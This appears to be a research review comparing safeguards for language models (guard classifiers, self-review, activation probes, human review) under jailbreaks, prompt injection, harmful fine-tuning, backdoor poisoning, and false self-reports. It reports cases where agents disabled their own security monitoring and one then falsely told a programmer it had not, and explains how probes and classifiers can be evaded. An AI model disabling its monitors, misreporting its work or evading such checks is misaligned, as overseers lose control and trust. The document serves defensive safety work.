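Some of the drop in accuracy occurred because accuracy also counts harmless prompts, which made up over a third of the public set but only 10 of the 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard's recall on harmful prompts, estimated from the published scores, fell from about 90% to between 29% and 36%, so its weakness on new attacks is real. Llama Guard 3-8B's accuracy also fell, from 51.1% to 24.8%, but its recall was only about 20% on both sets. Its accuracy was higher on the public set mainly because it correctly passed the harmless prompts. The recall figures are approximate because the paper's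 counts of harmless prompts don't quite add up. A buyer should ask for recall and the false-positive rate separately.

Two of the guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained the harmful material that the guard was supposed to stop. Young counted these cases automatically and checked only a sample by hand. They probably occur because developers build such guards from general chat models, which can revert to answering prompts.

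An operator can limit the damage by never showing a guard's output to users and by treating a missing verdict as a flag. If the software looks only for the word "unsafe" and releases everything else, a guard that answers the question instead of giving a verdict lets the request through. A classifier that produces only a score, like Anthropic's output classifier or an activation probe, can't fail this way.

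Young's prompts were single messages in English that didn't change when a guard blocked them. An attacker who could keep trying might get past the guards considerably more often.

### Self-review under attack

The self-review tests described earlier are closer to Young's test than to a bounty programme. Kim and colleagues used stored jailbreak prompts, and Brown and colleagues used a suffix that targeted the generator's refusals, not the judge. An attacker who knew about the review would try to defeat both the refusals and the judge with one prompt.

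The most relevant result is from Anthropic's trial of self-assessment as a live block, which let more than half of the attacks through. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers did far better on the synthetic jailbreaks. The attacks and models were different, so these results can't be used to rank the two designs, but they are a reason not to rely on self-assessment alone to stop determined attackers. They also provide little evidence of how well a full loop that rewrites the answer would resist jailbreaks. OpenAI's refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra doesn't help with that question, because it measures the effect of refusal training, not of reviewing a finished answer.

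The generator may detect a disguised attack that a smaller classifier misses, but the attacker's prompt has already influenced it. It is also a chat model, so it could continue the conversation instead of giving a verdict, as Young's two guards did.

The red-teaming rounds give a rough idea of how many hours a skilled attacker needs to get past a classifier. Self-review needs the same kind of test before it can be compared. A company that has both could give the same testers the same questions and the same generator, once with only self-review switched on and once with only the classifier. OpenAI's work with UK AISI shows that switching off individual protections for a test is practical. Both checks should have the same false-positive rate, and half of the testers should start with each system so that practice doesn't favour either one.

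Such a test would have to be very large if it counted only high-risk vulnerabilities. The company would need roughly 900,000 attempts on each design to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as wide as the one between Anthropic's oldest and newest systems. A smaller company could give each tester a fixed number of hours and count how many of the questions they get the system to answer. Partial successes are much more common than universal jailbreaks, so a few dozen testers might be enough to reveal a large difference.

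## What still works when the generator is compromised

A generator is compromised when a jailbreak, instructions hidden in its input, or a change to its weights makes it break the operator's rules. Even without an attacker, a model can misreport its own behaviour, which causes much the same problem for anyone who relies on the report.

A check remains useful if whatever went wrong in the generator doesn't also affect the check. Self-review is the least separate from the generator, followed by an activation probe, a separate text classifier and human review. None of this separation helps if the generator can edit the software that runs the check.

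### A jailbreak within one conversation

A jailbreak leaves the model's weights alone. It is text in the conversation, and its effect normally ends when the conversation does.

When a model reviews its answer in the same conversation, the jailbreak is still in its context, which is probably one reason Anthropic's self-assessment let 54% of attacks through when it ran as a live block. A review in a fresh context can leave out the user's messages. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested this against an attacker that kept revising its prompt. The model judged its own answer without seeing the rest of the conversation, and the system sent a refusal instead if the model found the answer harmful. The results differed sharply between the two models in the study, so success with one generator may not carry over to another.

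An early version of that defence used a classifier to decide which requests needed protection. The classifier labelled 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. The researchers then dropped this step and had the defence review every answer.

An activation probe reads activations that the jailbreak helped to produce, so a well-disguised jailbreak can weaken the probe's signal, as Karne found with indirect wording. But Anthropic's production cascade uses a probe as its first stage, and testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in that cascade in 198,000 attempts.

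A separate classifier also reads the attacker's text, but it has its own weights and does not take part in the conversation. Anthropic cited this separation in June 2026, when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Pliny posted screenshots and described getting useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that the method had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a known weakness of nearly all language models. Anthropic said its strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, so overcoming the model's refusals does not disable them. It added that some of the posted outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available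 information.

Nothing a user types into a chat can switch off a classifier that runs separately from the model. But the classifier can still miss an attack, as the Amazon researchers' jailbreak showed. Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the White House's report on a Fable jailbreak, as saying that the jailbreak involved IT experts asking the model to help find and patch bugs. Such requests are hard for any classifier to judge because defenders make them every day.

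The reply also applies only to subjects the classifiers cover. Psychological manipulation is not among the subjects Anthropic has named for Fable 5's classifiers, so the model's refusals may have been the main protection there. The finding that the posted answers were harmless comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

A jailbreak has no direct effect on a human reviewer, who reads the conversation later and doesn't follow the instructions in it. But the reviewer will probably never see an attack that no automatic check flags.

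### Instructions hidden in a document or web page

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page, and the page contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to an outside address. A check that reads only the user's message would miss the attack, because the request itself is harmless.

Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers to state in the system prompt that content from tools, documents and searches is untrusted. The model should then report any instructions it finds there instead of following them. This is worth doing, but it relies on the generator to apply the rule, which a compromised generator has already failed to do.

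Self-review is weak here if it runs in the same context. The web page's hidden line is still present, and the action appears as the model's own earlier turn. In tests by Khullar and colleagues, reviewers were more lenient towards code with planted flaws when it was presented this way. A fresh context can exclude the web page, but the reviewer then needs the user's original request, because emailing a customer list is not harmful in itself and the reviewer can tell only from the request that nobody asked for it.

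The same problem affects activation probes and text classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, since an email with an attachment contains no dangerous chemistry or malicious code. Developers can train probes specifically for this kind of attack, usually called prompt injection, and *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) lists it among the things that probes can monitor with little compute. A text classifier needs to read the tool results and the agent's actions as well as the chat. An attacker could also add a line addressed to the classifier.

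Later review has a more basic limit, because an agent can do damage before anyone looks. OpenAI warns in its developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* that its monitoring runs asynchronously, so an action may be complete before the system flags a concern, and stopping the request does not undo it. Coverage also depends on how a developer connects to the model. The system can stop the conversation for some requests but only send an alert for others, and it does not monitor requests made through the Chat Completions interface. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. For an email, approval has to come before it is sent, and the person approving it should see the recipient and the attachment, not just the agent's description of them.

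### Changed weights

A small amount of fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The models refused at least 91% of a standard set of harmful requests before fine-tuning and at most 6% after training on 100 examples.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which this happened with harmless data. Screening the data for attacks is also difficult. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with little or no effect on their own can implant a backdoor once someone mixes in clean examples of the same kind.

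Which checks remain depends on who runs the model. If attackers run the weights on their own machines, they can remove every check outside the weights. The text classifier and the human reviewers never see the traffic, and the attackers can leave out the probe and the review instruction. Only the model's own training is left, and Lee and colleagues' results show that the refusals are easy to undo. If a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's service, the company still runs the model and can keep all of its checks.

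Lee and colleagues provide evidence about two of the checks in that second situation. They trained probes on the original models to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then applied the same probes to the altered models. On models trained on 100 harmful examples, AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.995, so the probes could often still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. But with the old thresholds, the probe classified at most 60% of the prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests, little better than chance.

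An invented example shows how both results can hold. If harmful prompts score 3, harmless ones score 1 and the threshold is 2, the probe makes no mistakes. If fine-tuning then lowers every score by 2, harmful prompts score 1 and harmless ones −1. The ranking is still perfect, but the probe flags nothing. Resetting the threshold with harmless prompts alone helped only in some cases, and accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%. Two thirds of the prompts in that test were harmful, so flagging everything would have been 67% accurate.

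The separate text classifier did better. Llama Guard 3 rated between 84% and 98% of the altered models' answers unsafe, compared with at most 9% for the original models. These figures may overstate how well the classifier works, because the requests were blunt and the models had not learned to disguise their answers. The researchers also used Llama Guard 3 to measure harm, so they had no separate count of what it missed. An attacker could also train a generator to write its harmful answers in a code that the classifier can't read.

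Lee and colleagues did not test self-review. A model fine-tuned to stop refusing might still give a correct verdict when asked, since the probes show that the altered models still represent harmful and harmless prompts differently. But models with no safety training separate the same prompts almost as well, so this difference alone is weak evidence of how a model will behave. An attacker who controls the training data could also include examples in which the verdict is always "harmless".

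A company that offers fine-tuning can try to protect the model's weights. Lee and colleagues froze the layers that seemed to matter most for refusal and trained only the rest. Models trained on only 100 harmful examples still stopped refusing. One model refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests when 5% of its training set was harmful, but only 8% to 14% when 15% was harmful. Freezing may therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but not stop someone who can choose how much of the data is harmful.

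### False reports with no attacker

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents weakened the systems monitoring them. On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol turned off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's Slack chats, and it treated that as a reason to suppress the alerts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

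OpenAI discovered the other case on October 6. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra was moving a program to a new setup and removed its monitoring to match the code it was copying from, then told the programmer it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

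Neither account involved a jailbreak. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggests this could be a "benign" form of over-persistence but does not yet have a satisfying explanation. When designing a check, the agent's motive matters less than whether it has access to the check. In both cases, the monitoring was separate from the agent's own judgment, but the agent could still change it.

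A check has to be outside both the generator's weights and its permissions. An agent that edits code should not be able to change the monitor's settings, alert destination or logs. If the agent has to work on software that includes monitoring, the system that launches the software can refuse to start it without the monitor. A second system can raise an alarm when expected monitoring data stops arriving, so that missing data isn't mistaken for an absence of problems.

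The false denial also shows that an agent's account of what it did can be unreliable. A reviewer in a fresh context, whether a model or a person, could have compared the agent's claim with the code change and found the missing monitor. A text classifier that received only the agent's closing message could not have made that comparison. An activation probe runs in the serving software, which an agent normally can't edit, but there is no particular reason to expect a probe trained on harmful content to react to a deleted line of code. It would have to be trained to detect dishonesty, which is a different and probably harder task.

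### The four cases compared

In the table, "evidence" marks a judgment based on a test or a reported incident, and "argument" marks one based on how the check works. Most of the evidence comes from one or two studies. The row for changed weights applies only if the company still runs the model.

| What went wrong | Self-review | Activation probe | Separate text classifier | Later human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
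| Jailbreak in one conversation | Weak as a live block in the same context; mixed in a fresh one (evidence) | Useful, especially with a text classifier (evidence) | Stays in force, but attackers can fool it too (evidence) | Works if something flags the conversation (argument) |
| Hidden instructions | Too lenient in the same context (evidence) | Needs training on this kind of attack (argument) | Needs to read tool results and actions (argument) | Can't undo a completed action (argument) |
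| Changed weights | May have changed along with the refusals (argument) | Often ranks well, but the threshold fails (evidence) | Still flags most answers to blunt requests (evidence) | Works if something flags the conversation (argument) |
| False report, no attacker | The agent's own account can be false (evidence) | Needs training to recognise dishonesty (argument) | Works if it reads the actions and the agent can't disable it (argument) | Works from logs that the agent can't edit (argument) |

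### Whether the generator should judge itself at all

The argument against self-review is that the same weights and context that produced a harmful answer are used to judge it. If a jailbreak has led a model to treat its task as writing a novel, the model may also review its answer as part of a novel. The most direct evidence is the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. They also cite Tsui and colleagues, who found that models corrected errors in text from elsewhere but failed to correct identical errors in their own. Other researchers have suggested that copies of a capable model might one day deliberately cover for each other. Khullar and colleagues point out that self-attribution bias can have similar consequences in much weaker models, without any such intention.

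*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that some models, after training on harmless reasoning tasks, began to reason themselves out of refusing harmful requests. The researchers added sentences from one model's reasoning to harmful prompts, and these sentences got past the safeguards of the model's original version and of models from other families. The researchers did not test how those models would judge a finished answer. Still, a generator's reasoning may contain persuasive text that works like a jailbreak, so an operator who shows that reasoning to a judge should test the judge with and without it.

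Defenders of self-review reply that models often recognise in a second step what they failed to refuse in the first. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, Vicuna caught nearly all of its own failures when it judged them in a fresh context. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* says frontier models lack "metacognitive coherence", meaning they may answer a request they would classify as harmful if asked. It finds that models given a basic prompt detected misuse relatively well, and concludes that simple additions around a model could make detection much more robust.

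The second step can start before the answer is finished. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) interrupts the model partway through its answer with a line such as "Let's check if the generated text is harmful or harmless". If the model classifies the text as harmful, it goes back and writes a safer version. This review can work even though the attack is still in the model's context.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Self-review helps when the model could recognise the harm but did not check for it, or when the attack made the model more likely to answer without impairing its ability to recognise harm. It helps much less when the attack also impairs that ability, and most of the evidence for the reply comes from attacks that were not designed to do so. The reply has hardly been tested on models whose weights have been changed. Self-review can therefore be a useful extra layer,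 but an operator who expects determined attackers needs at least one check that the generator's context can't influence.

### How independent a separate classifier is

A separate classifier may still share the generator's weaknesses. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the company's classifiers as prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models. Language models also wrote most of the training examples for its constitutional classifiers, and a Claude model chose which of the 133 million unfiltered contractor exchanges people should read. If the whole model family fails to recognise some dangerous technique, the generator could explain it, the training data could omit it, the classifier could miss it, and human reviewers might never receive the conversation.

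If the classifier and generator come from the same model family, whether a problem affects both depends on when it arose. A jailbreak in one conversation or a customer's fine-tuning affects one copy of the generator and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. A backdoor or knowledge gap from shared pretraining could be present in both models. So could errors in the classifier's training data, whichever company's model wrote it. Buying a classifier from another company reduces the risk of a shared backdoor, but it may do little about shared knowledge gaps, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

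Checks built on the generator's own computation are even less independent. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a model to detect jailbreaks, and the resulting detector outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. A probe did about as well as a classifier 2% of the model's size. Both detectors perform well because they use the generator's internal computation, so a change to the generator can weaken them even if nobody changes the detectors themselves.

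Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, updated the models in 12 routine ways and tested the same probes again. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, did little harm. For each kind of quantization, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of tests. After fine-tuning, it fell by that much in 43% to 54% of tests, and in about one test in seven it ended up below 0.70. All of the fine-tuning was benign and taught the models to follow general instructions, behave more safely or remove personal information.

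Across all the updates, probes for personal information showed a large drop in accuracy in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for probes for harmful requests and 8% for a probe that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe. In a smaller comparison, probes that read the model's answers lost more accuracy than probes that read the prompts. A company whose probe reads both should therefore test it on answers from the updated model.

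The damage was usually easy to repair. Duan ran the old and the new model on the same unlabelled prompts, fitted a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan used a fairly lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or returned to above 0.70, but the probes for harmful requests returned to about their original AUROC. The method needs a trustworthy copy of the old model, and Duan did not test it on a model that an attacker had altered.

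Results vary more when a company replaces the model with a different one. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* tried to move probes between models using unlabelled text, and averaging over several source models closed only 38% to 46% of the gap where there was room to improve. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), however, found that probes carried over to distilled models even though the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated. A builder can try the old probe first, but should measure its recall at the live threshold before relying on it, because AUROC can be good even when the threshold no longer works.

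A company should be especially careful if it uses the probe's score in training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that when developers fine-tune a model against a fixed probe, the score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. The study also tests probes that developers update or retrain as the model changes. A separate probe that plays no part in training gives the company another way to notice if the first has stopped working.
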